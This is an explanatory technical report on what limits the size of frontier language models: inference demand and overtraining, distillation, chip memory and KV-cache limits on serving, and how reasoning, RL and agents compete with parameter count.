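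Heavy use favours a smaller model, but as the model shrinks, reaching the same performance soon takes much more training compute. A hundredfold increase in use, from 10 trillion tokens to 1,000 trillion, therefore cuts the best model size by only a little more than half.

These numbers depend on the formula fitted to the training data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes another fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, in which the benefit of extra training text diminishes faster. Under that fit, a model half Chinchilla's size needs about 7 trillion training tokens and 2.5 times the training compute to match it, and uses less compute overall only after serving about 13 trillion tokens.

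### Does extra training keep working?

The last row of the table has about 3,700 training tokens per parameter, whereas most of the runs behind the Chinchilla formula had fewer than 100. To test more extreme ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss and error on a broad set of benchmarks kept falling up to the highest ratios tested, but only the smallest model was trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter. The others stopped at 1,000 or fewer.

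When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much the models would improve with much longer training. Even when fitted to all the runs, the formula did not match the longest runs of the smallest model well. The best model sizes in the lower rows of the table are therefore probably too small.

The experiments also leave open whether a small model can always match a larger one. Harm de Vries had earlier suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size cannot. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence of such a limit, since all their models kept improving. But a model can improve indefinitely without reaching the larger model's loss, and the corrected Chinchilla fit implies a limit at about 15%.

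The method also requires developers to predict demand before training starts. According to Erdil, demand for AI products in 2023 probably far exceeded what developers had expected.

### Today's traffic

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. OpenAI reported more than 800 million in October 2025 on its page for that year's developer conference (2025), and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a collective 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

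Traffic through the API that other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models has grown faster still. In *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, Willison (2025) noted 200 million tokens a minute for 2023 and 6 billion for October 2025. Coconote's machine transcript of the speech he was covering gives 300 million for 2023. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI put the figure at more than 15 billion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2023 level.

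At that rate, OpenAI's API processes 2.5 trillion tokens in less than three hours. Google's API handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), so it takes about 80 minutes. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, or 2.5 trillion every 1.7 hours. A year earlier, OpenRouter took more than three days to process 2.5 trillion, based on figures in its *State of AI 2026* (2026).

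These totals cover many models, and they include text that agents read repeatedly, which takes little compute when the system has stored its earlier results. But the margin is so wide that neither point matters much for a 70-billion-parameter model. Even OpenAI's API traffic in 2023 would have reached 2.5 trillion tokens in six to nine days. Overtraining a widely used model of Chinchilla's quality was already clearly worthwhile.

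For the largest models, the supply of training text limits how small a model can be made more than the amount of traffic does. The sparse model worked out earlier for GPT-6 Astra's compute has eight times as many total parameters as active ones. It has 1.1 trillion active parameters and trains on 137 trillion tokens. If the proportions of the corrected fit hold for such a model, halving its active parameters without losing performance would take about 340 trillion tokens. At the level of OpenAI's API traffic, the smaller model would save enough inference compute to offset the extra training compute in about ten days.

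Finding 340 trillion tokens is harder. A developer with 200 trillion unique tokens would need fewer than two passes over them to reach that total, but one with 50 trillion good tokens would need almost seven. In the sparse models that Jha and colleagues trained, repetition began to hurt performance at four passes. A shortage of good text therefore limits how far developers can shrink their largest models by overtraining, even when they expect very heavy use.

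### Llama and GPT-4o

Meta's Llama models are the clearest public example of overtraining. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) introduced models trained on 2 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. This raised the 70-billion-parameter model from 29 training tokens per parameter to 214, and increased its training compute 7.5-fold at the same size. At the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for its largest model, Llama 3 70B's compute would have suited a model with about 160 billion parameters.

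OpenAI doesn't publish such figures, but it charged a sixth as much for GPT-4o's output tokens as for the original GPT-4's. Erdil considers the rapid growth in demand after GPT-4 one of the main reasons the leading models shrank. The lower price is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it, since better chips, better software and lower profit margins also make tokens cheaper. Erdil also used these prices to estimate GPT-4o's size, so that estimate is not independent evidence.

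OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already playing down model size in April 2023. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, he compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clock speeds, which had turned out to be a dead end.

### Distillation

Developers can also improve a small model by distilling a larger one into it. In ordinary training, the small "student" model learns only from the token that came next in the text. In distillation, it can instead learn from the larger "teacher" model's probability for every possible next token, which also indicates which other words would have been plausible. A simpler method is to train the student on text generated by the teacher. Erdil thinks that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models.

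*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured when distillation is worthwhile, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. With a modest amount of text, a student learned more from a teacher than from ordinary training. With enough text or compute, ordinary training always caught up, and the amount needed grew with the size of the student. Distillation is therefore most useful to a developer who wants a good small model but lacks the compute or text to overtrain one.

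Running the teacher also adds to the compute required. Training the student takes 6 FLOP per student parameter for each token, and running the teacher on the same token takes 2 FLOP per teacher parameter. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, running it takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. A developer can store the teacher's output and use it to train several students, which divides the teacher's compute among them.

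Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who wants only one small model and has no teacher model yet should train the small model directly. Distillation can be the better choice if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A more capable teacher can produce a worse student than a less capable one would, if the student is too weak to imitate it.

Developers have used distillation widely. Busbridge and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Gemini models among those that did better with it than with ordinary pretraining, though they also cite one study that found the opposite. Their own experiments used models far smaller than GPT-4o, so they can't show how much smaller distillation allowed GPT-4o to be.

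### Why the largest model can still grow

Many customers pay for the tokens they use, but Sardana and colleagues count served tokens only as a cost. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the revenue growth to strong demand for AI. If customers pay more for a token than it costs to produce, additional use helps pay for more chips. A larger model can then be more profitable if customers will pay enough extra for its better answers.

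This argument is weaker for consumer products. OpenAI reported just over 50 million subscribers when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so about one user in 18 paid. Free users bring in some advertising revenue, but a developer still has good reason to give them a small model.

New chips also take time to arrive, even when revenue is growing. If demand suddenly exceeds capacity, a smaller model lets a developer serve more people with the chips it has. This probably mattered more in 2023 than it does now. Erdil did not expect demand to keep growing as fast as it had after GPT-4, and thought the resulting pressure to shrink models would ease.

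Developers can also serve several sizes at once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The largest is roughly compute-optimal, and Meta heavily overtrained the other two. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual pattern for recent model families. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026 with nearly the same intelligence as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to 赛博禅心's report from the launch, *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Customers who don't need Astra can use Sol, so Astra doesn't have to be cheap enough for everyone.

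Distillation gives a developer with many users a reason to train a large teacher model, even if few customers use it directly. The size of a developer's most popular model may therefore be a poor indicator of the size of the largest one it has trained.

The history since 2023 also suggests that the size of the largest models depends on more than the number of users. OpenAI's traffic kept growing after 2024, yet estimates and leaks suggest its leading models became larger again. Training compute grew over the same period and raised the optimal model size, so serving many users may still have kept these models smaller than they would otherwise be.

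In sparse models, having many users mainly gives developers a reason to limit active parameters, so they can still add experts as long as the serving chips have enough memory.

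## How does chip memory limit the size of a model that can be served?

A busy system has to keep all of a model's experts in the chips' fast memory (HBM), so a model with too many total parameters is slow or expensive to serve, even if few of them are active. Nesov thinks this kept the models of 2024 several times smaller than their training compute would have justified.

### One step of decode

Each decode pass produces the next token for a whole batch of requests. The chips read the weights once for the batch, but they read a separate KV cache for each request. Reading and arithmetic overlap, so whichever takes longer sets the length of the pass:

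reading time = (weights + all caches) / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × active parameters × requests / FLOP per second

When only a few requests are processed together, most of the time goes into reading weights, and adding another request takes almost no extra time. In an April 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, who led the 2022 study of serving PaLM and now runs the chip company MatX, calculates when this stops being true. If the caches are small, arithmetic takes as long as reading at about 300 requests times the ratio of total to active parameters, or 2,400 requests for a ratio of 8. With fewer requests, fewer users share the cost of reading the weights, and without batching a token can cost a thousand times as much.

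A single token uses only a few experts, but different requests use different ones. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the share of experts that a batch of *b* requests needs, assuming that the router picks all experts equally often:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*

Here *s* is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, so *s* is 56. One request needs 2% of the experts in a layer, a batch of 32 needs 44%, and a batch of 256 needs 99%, so in large batches the total parameter count determines how long it takes to read the weights.

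Memory bandwidth sets the speed of each pass, and memory capacity limits how many users can share the cost of running it, because their caches have to fit into HBM beside the weights.

### How much memory a cache needs

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, so a token takes 2,048 numbers per layer and about 258,000 in all. At one byte per number, that is roughly 260 kilobytes per token, or 26 gigabytes for a request of 100,000 tokens.

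An H100 server has 640 gigabytes of HBM. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up 405 gigabytes, which leaves room for nine requests with 26-gigabyte caches. On each pass, the server reads 71 gigabytes per request, 26 for the request's cache and 45 for its share of the weights. A GB200 rack has about 14 terabytes, enough for the weights and more than 500 of these requests. Each request's share of the weights is then less than one gigabyte, so the rack reads only about 27 gigabytes per request.

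Smaller caches have a similar effect. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for texts of a million tokens, the cache of DeepSeek's V4 models takes about 2% of the memory that a common design would need. That design also stores eight keys and eight values per layer for each token, each consisting of 128 two-byte numbers. With V4 Pro's 61 layers, it would need 250 kilobytes per token, so V4 Pro needs about 5. A million-token text therefore takes about 5 gigabytes, compared with 260 for Llama. DeepSeek shrank the cache mainly by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens.

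*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further cut in cache size, to 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model needed. Several layers share one cache, and most of its numbers take four bits each. The 890 bytes don't include a small separate cache for the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the length of the text.

Outsiders know much less about the caches of closed models. Reiner Pope tried to infer the size of Gemini 3.1's cache from Google's prices, which rise by 50% when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. He assumed that beyond this length, reading the cache takes longer than the arithmetic, and that the model has 100 billion active parameters. These assumptions imply a cache of 100 billion / (300 × 200,000), or about 1.7 kilobytes per token. Nesov instead assumes that cache size grows with the square root of active parameters, with a constant between Llama's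 and DeepSeek's, which gives 63 kilobytes per token for the same model. The two estimates differ almost 40-fold, so it is very uncertain how many long requests can share a closed model's weights.

### Why more chips don't simply solve the problem

If a model doesn't fit into one scale-up system, the operator can divide it among several, for example by spreading the experts of every layer across all of them. With two racks, about half of the traffic between tokens and their experts then crosses between the racks in every layer. Reiner Pope estimates that the links between racks are about eight times slower than those inside a rack.

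A pipeline needs much less traffic between systems. The first system holds the first group of layers, the second holds the next group, and so on, so a token crosses each boundary only once per pass. But the systems work on each token one after another, so two racks in a pipeline take twice as long to read the weights as a single scale-up system with the same total number of chips, all of which could read at once. Each crossing also adds a delay. Pope guesses a few milliseconds, but warns that this could be wrong by a factor of ten.

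Pipelines also don't reduce the memory each chip needs for caches. To keep four systems busy, the operator needs to run four batches at once. Each system holds a quarter of the layers, so it stores only a quarter of each request's cache, but it does this for four times as many requests, which cancels the saving. Pope concludes that pipelines solve the problem of fitting the weights but not the caches, and says that operators make little use of them in inference.

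### Nesov's limit

In June 2026, Nesov turned these constraints into an upper limit on total parameters. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- Each user should get up to 80 tokens per second.
- The system generates three tokens per pass on average. It does this by speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. A pass can therefore take 37.5 milliseconds.
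- Weights fill half of the HBM, and caches fill the other half.
- Each weight takes four bits, or half a byte.
- An operator can link several scale-up systems in a pipeline, but doesn't spread the experts of one layer beyond a single system.

Let *T* be the time the chips need to read all of their HBM once. Each system in the pipeline spends *T*/2 reading its weights. It also reads the caches of the batch passing through, but with *N* systems and *N* batches in circulation, these are only 1/*N* of the caches it holds. Over the whole pipeline, cache reading therefore adds up to *T*/2, whatever the length:

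time per pass = *N* × *T*/2 + *T*/2 = (*N* + 1) × *T*/2

For this to stay within 37.5 milliseconds, *N* + 1 can be at most 75 milliseconds divided by *T*. Nesov puts *T* at 20 milliseconds for an H100, so *N* + 1 is at most 3.75 and the pipeline can have at most two servers. Storing two parameters per byte in half of the memory gives one parameter per byte of HBM, so two servers with 640 gigabytes each can hold a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters.

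The table gives Nesov's limits at 80 tokens per second. The last column applies the same formula to 40.

| System and year | HBM | Time to read it | Longest pipeline at 80 tokens/s | Limit at 80 tokens/s | Limit at 40 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 servers | 1.3 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| H200 server, 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 server | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
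| GB200 rack, 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 racks | 27 trillion | 70 trillion |
| GB300 rack, 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 rack | 20 trillion | 60 trillion |

The H200 has a lower limit than the H100 despite having more memory, mostly because a pipeline has to consist of whole servers. If a pipeline could use a fraction of a server, the limits would be about 1.8 trillion parameters for the H100, 1.7 trillion for the H200, 29 trillion for the GB200 and 22 trillion for the GB300. Adding memory to a chip does little to raise this limit unless the chip can also read the memory faster.

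The move from servers to racks raised the limit about 16-fold because a rack has nine times as many chips reading in parallel, and each chip reads about twice as fast. Reiner Pope also argues that larger scale-up systems allow larger models mainly because of their combined bandwidth, not their capacity.

Compressing the caches has limited benefit. Even if they took no memory or time, a pipeline of H100 servers could read only 1.2 terabytes of weights in 37.5 milliseconds, or 2.4 trillion parameters at half a byte each.

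Most of Nesov's assumptions are generous. The formula leaves out network delays and any arithmetic the chips can't do while reading memory. Using 8-bit weights would halve every limit. Without speculative decoding, a pass could take at most 12.5 milliseconds, which is less time than an H100 needs to read two thirds of its memory. The target of 80 tokens per second is stricter, and halving it roughly triples the limits, or quadruples them for the H200.

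### Why 2024 was the tightest year

Nesov compares these limits with the compute-optimal size of a model with a total-to-active ratio of 8. For 2023, that size is about 1.4 trillion parameters, almost exactly what H100 servers could handle. For 2024, Nesov assumes a developer with 32,000 H100s, enough for about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. The compute-optimal model then has 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total, three to four times the hardware limit at the time.

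The racks then removed the constraint. The compute-optimal size rose to 7.2 trillion parameters for 2025 and 10 trillion for 2026, well below the memory limits of 27 trillion and 20 trillion. Nesov expects later hardware to leave even more room. On this account, a developer in 2024 had to choose between a model much smaller than its compute allowed and one that was slow and expensive to use.

But a slower model may have been acceptable. At 40 tokens per second, four H200 servers could just about hold the 4.2-trillion-parameter model. GPT-4 Turbo never exceeded 55 tokens per second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60, so developers were already selling models slower than Nesov's target.

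The memory limit also can't explain why the leading models became as small as they did. GPT-4o, at an estimated 200 billion parameters, would be less than a fifth of the H200 limit, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at perhaps 400 billion, a little over a third. Heavy demand and pressure to cut prices better explain those sizes. The memory limit is more useful for explaining why developers didn't also sell a much larger model to customers willing to pay for it.

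### Is memory capacity really the constraint?

Erdil argues that efficient systems built from Nvidia chips are rarely short of memory. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can do this at most 41 times a second. (Nesov's figure of 20 milliseconds assumes a slightly higher bandwidth, but the longest pipeline is two servers with either figure.) A system that generates more than 41 tokens per second for each user can't read all of its memory in each pass, so more memory wouldn't help.

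Erdil's threshold doesn't contradict Nesov, because it assumes one token per pass. With three tokens per pass, the threshold rises to about 124 tokens per second. At Nesov's 80 tokens per second, the chips have time to read all of their memory about one and a half times per pass, so memory capacity still matters.

According to Erdil, the main limit on speed is the delay when chips communicate. Chips that share a layer have to combine their partial results about four times per layer. Each exchange takes about 7 microseconds within a server, plus about 10 microseconds for each doubling of the number of servers. In a model with 100 layers, each doubling therefore adds about 4 milliseconds to a pass.

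In Erdil's simplified version of this analysis, the time per token for a dense model grows with the square root of its size. This fits well with Pope and colleagues' measurements on Google's chips, where PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. By this rule, a model ten times as large takes about three times as long per token, and serving doesn't suddenly become impractical at any particular size.

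Erdil's full calculation also allows for spreading experts across servers, which Nesov's doesn't. By this calculation, 100 H100s could serve GPT-4, with the leaked design, at 61 tokens per second per user. GPT-4's weights would take up 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, while those of Nesov's 4.2-trillion-parameter model would take up only 2.1 terabytes at four bits each. Nesov's model would cost more to run because it would have almost twice as many active parameters as GPT-4, but memory alone would not have ruled it out. Erdil's result is for short prompts, and with long ones the caches take up much more memory and bandwidth.

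### Spreading experts across servers

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether experts can work well when spread across ordinary servers. DeepSeek already spread the experts of its V3 model this way. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a way to hide the network delay by dividing the experts into groups. While the chips compute with one group, the network delivers the tokens for the next. This made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as in versions that didn't overlap the two steps, and up to almost twice as fast for work that needed quick responses.

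The method needs a network fast enough to move the data while the chips compute. For V4 Pro, each gigabyte per second of link bandwidth is enough to hide the communication behind 6.1 trillion FLOP per second of computation. Erdil puts each H100's bandwidth to other servers at 50 gigabytes per second, which would be enough for about 300 trillion FLOP per second, or 15% of the chip's 8-bit peak. The links inside a server, at 450 gigabytes per second, are enough for more than the full peak.

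Slow links would therefore hold back prefill more than decode. Erdil expects chips to reach half of their peak or more in prefill, but calculates that they reach only about 17% in decode for Llama 3 70B, because they spend so much time reading memory. This comparison covers only bandwidth, and each message also adds a fixed delay.

Nvidia is more sceptical, and its *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* calls it impractical to spread experts over many chips without the fast links in Nvidia's racks. In its tests, spreading the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 over 32 chips instead of 8 raised the output per chip by up to 1.8 times, at 100 tokens per second per user. The tests show the value of a large scale-up system but don't compare it with ordinary servers, and Nvidia has an interest in selling racks.

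Nesov accepts that DeepSeek-V3 is an exception but doubts that the approach would stay fast enough for the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about a sixth of the size Nesov considers compute-optimal for 2024, so it doesn't show whether the approach would be fast enough at that size.

Developers can also keep some parameters out of HBM altogether. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has 552 billion ordinary parameters and another 196 billion, about a quarter of the total, in lookup tables called Engram. These tables can stay in the slower, cheaper memory of the host computers. The last two to four tokens of the text determine which rows the model needs, so the system can fetch them in advance. Each token needs only about 12 kilobytes from tables of nearly 200 gigabytes. Experts are harder to fetch in advance, because in most layers the router chooses them only when the token arrives.

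### Were Google's models larger?

If small scale-up systems limited model size, Google should have been affected least, because it has connected its TPU chips in large groups with fast links for years. In 2022, it ran PaLM on a group of 64.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that this might be why Google's Gemini models had seemed to be ahead. Reiner Pope, who used to work on TPU design at Google, called larger scale-up systems "a huge unlock" but couldn't separate their effect from the effects of better sparse designs and training data.

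Public evidence about model sizes only weakly supports the memory explanation. OpenAI released GPT-4 only a year after PaLM, reportedly with more than three times as many total parameters, and served it on Nvidia chips. Among 2025 models, Li estimates that Gemini 2.5 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters and GPT-5 about 2 trillion. The larger estimate for Google's model fits the explanation, but the difference is no greater than the method's typical error. The size of Google's leading model in 2024 would be better evidence, but Google hasn't published it.

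Grok 3 is evidence against a strict limit. xAI released it in February 2025, before Nvidia's new racks were widely available, and Musk's figure for its size, 3 trillion parameters, is more than twice Nesov's limit for H100 servers. By Nesov's formula, a pipeline of five such servers could run a model of that size at about 50 tokens per second, not counting network delays. If Musk's figure is right, large models ran more slowly on the older servers, but a developer could still sell one.

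## Why do reasoning and agents compete with model size?

Until late 2024, the main way to get better answers from a language model was to train a better model. OpenAI's o1 then popularised reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer and do better on hard problems when they write more. Agents use even more tokens, because they work through a task in many steps and read files and search results. Processing each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A developer with a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose between a larger model and more tokens from a smaller one.

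### More tokens or more parameters

Suppose an operator can use 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per question and each attempt takes 1,000 tokens. That is enough compute for one attempt by a model with a trillion active parameters, or ten by a model with 100 billion. If the large model solves 40% of such questions and the small one has a 10% chance on each attempt, the small model has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of being right at least once. With a 5% chance per attempt, it would match the large model at about 40%, and with a 1% chance it would reach only about 10%.

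This calculation favors the small model because it assumes that a person or an automatic test can pick the right answer out of ten, and that the model has the same chance of solving every question. If the model always solves the same tenth of the questions and never solves the rest, ten attempts are no better than one.

Roberts and colleagues built this choice into a scaling law by adding a term for the number of attempts, *k*, to the Chinchilla formula:

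loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/*k*^γ

Here a low loss means that at least one of the *k* attempts is likely to be right. They held training compute (6ND) and inference compute (2N*k*) fixed, so halving the model's size doubles both the training tokens and the attempts. They fitted the law to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. A second version, which allows some questions to be much harder than others, gave even smaller optimal models.

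In one test, every model had the same training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the same inference budget. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and scored 49.9%. The best model with Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3%. Given these budgets, the small model would have trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and had 27 attempts at each question, while the larger one would have had two. Small models still did better after fine-tuning, although the recommended overtraining was less extreme. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also finds that heavy inference shifts the best model size and training length away from Chinchilla's.

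The tasks in these experiments were simple, and a model got credit if any of its attempts was right. Many real tasks can't be checked automatically, so the shift towards small models is probably weaker in practice.

### When the larger model wins

Counting only FLOP also makes small models look more efficient than they are. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds the memory access needed to read the KV cache for every new token. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model has 53 times as many parameters as the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but its cache for a text of 32,000 tokens is only 2.3 times as large (8 gigabytes versus 3.5). When the reasoning is long, reading the cache accounts for most of the resources used, so the small model loses most of its efficiency advantage.

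On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, only the Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gained from reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens. For smaller models, switching to a larger one worked better than reasoning for longer. Choosing model sizes this way reduced the resources needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

The threshold of 14 billion parameters is far below the size of any frontier model, and newer designs have much smaller caches. Sadhukhan and colleagues therefore give a good reason to avoid very small reasoning models, but they don't show that a trillion active parameters are better than 100 billion.

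A more general argument for size is that extra attempts help only a model that has some chance of success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a weak model mostly repeats its failures. Suppose that, on a very hard problem, the large model from the example above succeeds in 5% of attempts and the small one in 0.1%. With 100 times the original budget, the large model gets 100 attempts and almost certainly succeeds, while the small one gets 1,000 and has a 63% chance of succeeding. When success is rare, a model that costs ten times as much per token is worth using if it is more than about ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt. Growing inference budgets can therefore favour large models on the hardest problems, although they favour small ones on easier work.

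### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In RL training, a model generates attempts at tasks and then learns from them. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts each token of an attempt as at least one and a third ordinary training tokens. RL training therefore raises a model's training compute without adding parameters.

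At a fixed total budget, moving compute to RL reduces the best model size only modestly. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide compute between pretraining and RL, using chess-playing language models of up to a billion parameters. The best share for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as budgets grew, and the best split of the remaining compute between model size and data stayed close to Chinchilla's. By the square-root rule, giving RL 28% of the compute makes the best model 15% smaller, and giving it half makes the model 29% smaller. RL's best share may not keep rising. In the model from *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), it eventually falls again, and pretraining always keeps the largest share.

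RL has a larger effect on model size when developers use it as a substitute for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning techniques of late 2024 gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. It calls this a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies with the benchmark. Under the square-root rule, the optimal model for a tenth of the compute is about a third of the size.

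Large models also slow RL training, because they take longer to generate each token and the tokens of an attempt must be generated one after another. Suppose each attempt runs to 100,000 tokens and training needs 2,000 successive rounds. At 100 tokens per second this takes 23 days, and at 44 tokens per second it takes 53. Extra chips can run more attempts in parallel but don't make any single attempt much faster. Developers can recover some of the time by starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish.

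Generation also uses the chips less efficiently than training does. Generating the attempts takes a quarter of the FLOP, but it would take 44% of the chip time if the chips reach 17% of their peak speed in decode, as Erdil calculates for Llama 3 70B, and 40% in training.

However, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that larger ones learned more efficiently, with diminishing gains. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because it could complete more training steps. Shen and colleagues found that lower pretraining loss reliably predicted better results after RL, which gives developers a reason to keep improving the base model. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small game-playing networks entirely by RL in *An Empirical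 Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.43 or 0.44, only slightly more slowly than the square root.

None of these experiments came near frontier scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calls a run of 100,000 GPU-hours massive, but the 100,000 GPUs OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra could supply that many GPU-hours in one hour.

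Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. A model with 600 billion active parameters uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text, more than half of what GPT-4's training took. A developer can then train a smaller model on the text. Epoch AI points out that it's unclear whether to count the compute used to generate the text as part of the smaller model's training compute.

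### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". It was very large and did no extended reasoning before answering. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that an OpenAI employee called it the largest model in the world, but OpenAI never published its size. *GPT-4.5*, an issue of the Interconnects newsletter, suggested that the model had 5 to 7 trillion total parameters, about 600 billion of them active, and used roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute, but stressed that no released numbers supported this. If GPT-4.5 had the same ratio of total to active parameters as GPT-4, about 6 according to leaked figures, those totals would mean 0.8 to 1.1 trillion active parameters.

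Those totals are plausible given the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, that comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute. The compute-optimal size at a ratio of 8 would then be 3.3 to 7.1 trillion total parameters.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists a price of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost a thirtieth as much for input and a fifteenth as much for output. The reasoning model o1 cost $15 for input and $60 for output. GPT-4.5 could also be slow, and one response Willison requested took 112 seconds.

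The reason may be the time needed to read memory, which Nesov estimates. A model with about 7 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would have needed a pipeline of five 8-chip Nvidia B200 servers. Reading the weights and the active caches would have taken 68 milliseconds per pass. Even with three tokens per pass, the model could have generated at most about 44 tokens per second. Nvidia's 72-chip racks would have removed this limit, but there were probably not yet enough of them available. Nesov adds that if GPT-4.5 ran faster than this, it may have been smaller.

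When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it said it might not keep offering the model to developers. Less than seven weeks later, on 14 April, it announced that it would stop doing so and recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement (OpenAI developer forum, 2025). GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that ChatGPT users would still be able to choose GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to the returns to post-training, the stages after pretraining that include RL. Developers had typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Epoch AI illustrates the change with a model like GPT-4.5, which might need $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million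 of post-training would match its performance.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and computing power for experiments. RL methods need a lot of testing, and each test takes longer on a larger model. Good training tasks were also scarce. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, since Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. The cost of serving users may also have been a reason, but Epoch AI is unsure how much it mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a cheaper one.

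This is an outside reconstruction, but it fits what happened next. Developers could expand post-training without adding much to total compute only while it was a small part of that total. By one estimate cited by Epoch AI, they could expand it tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, further growth requires a larger overall budget. OpenAI returned to a larger training run with GPT-6 Astra, so the move to a smaller model in 2025 seems to have delayed the growth of model size by a year or two.

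### Agents re-read their context

The venture capital firm a16z studied usage on OpenRouter and found that agentic use was growing fastest, with longer prompts and more turns per session. Nearly all of the resulting traffic is input. On a typical day in mid-2026, input made up 98.0% of OpenRouter's tokens for GPT-5.5, 98.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 98.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 98.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

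*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) shows where this input comes from, using recordings of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agents took 8.8 steps on average to handle a request. At each step, the model receives the whole session history again, with the latest file or test result added to the end. In the median step, it received 119,000 tokens it had already processed and 875 new ones, and wrote 214.

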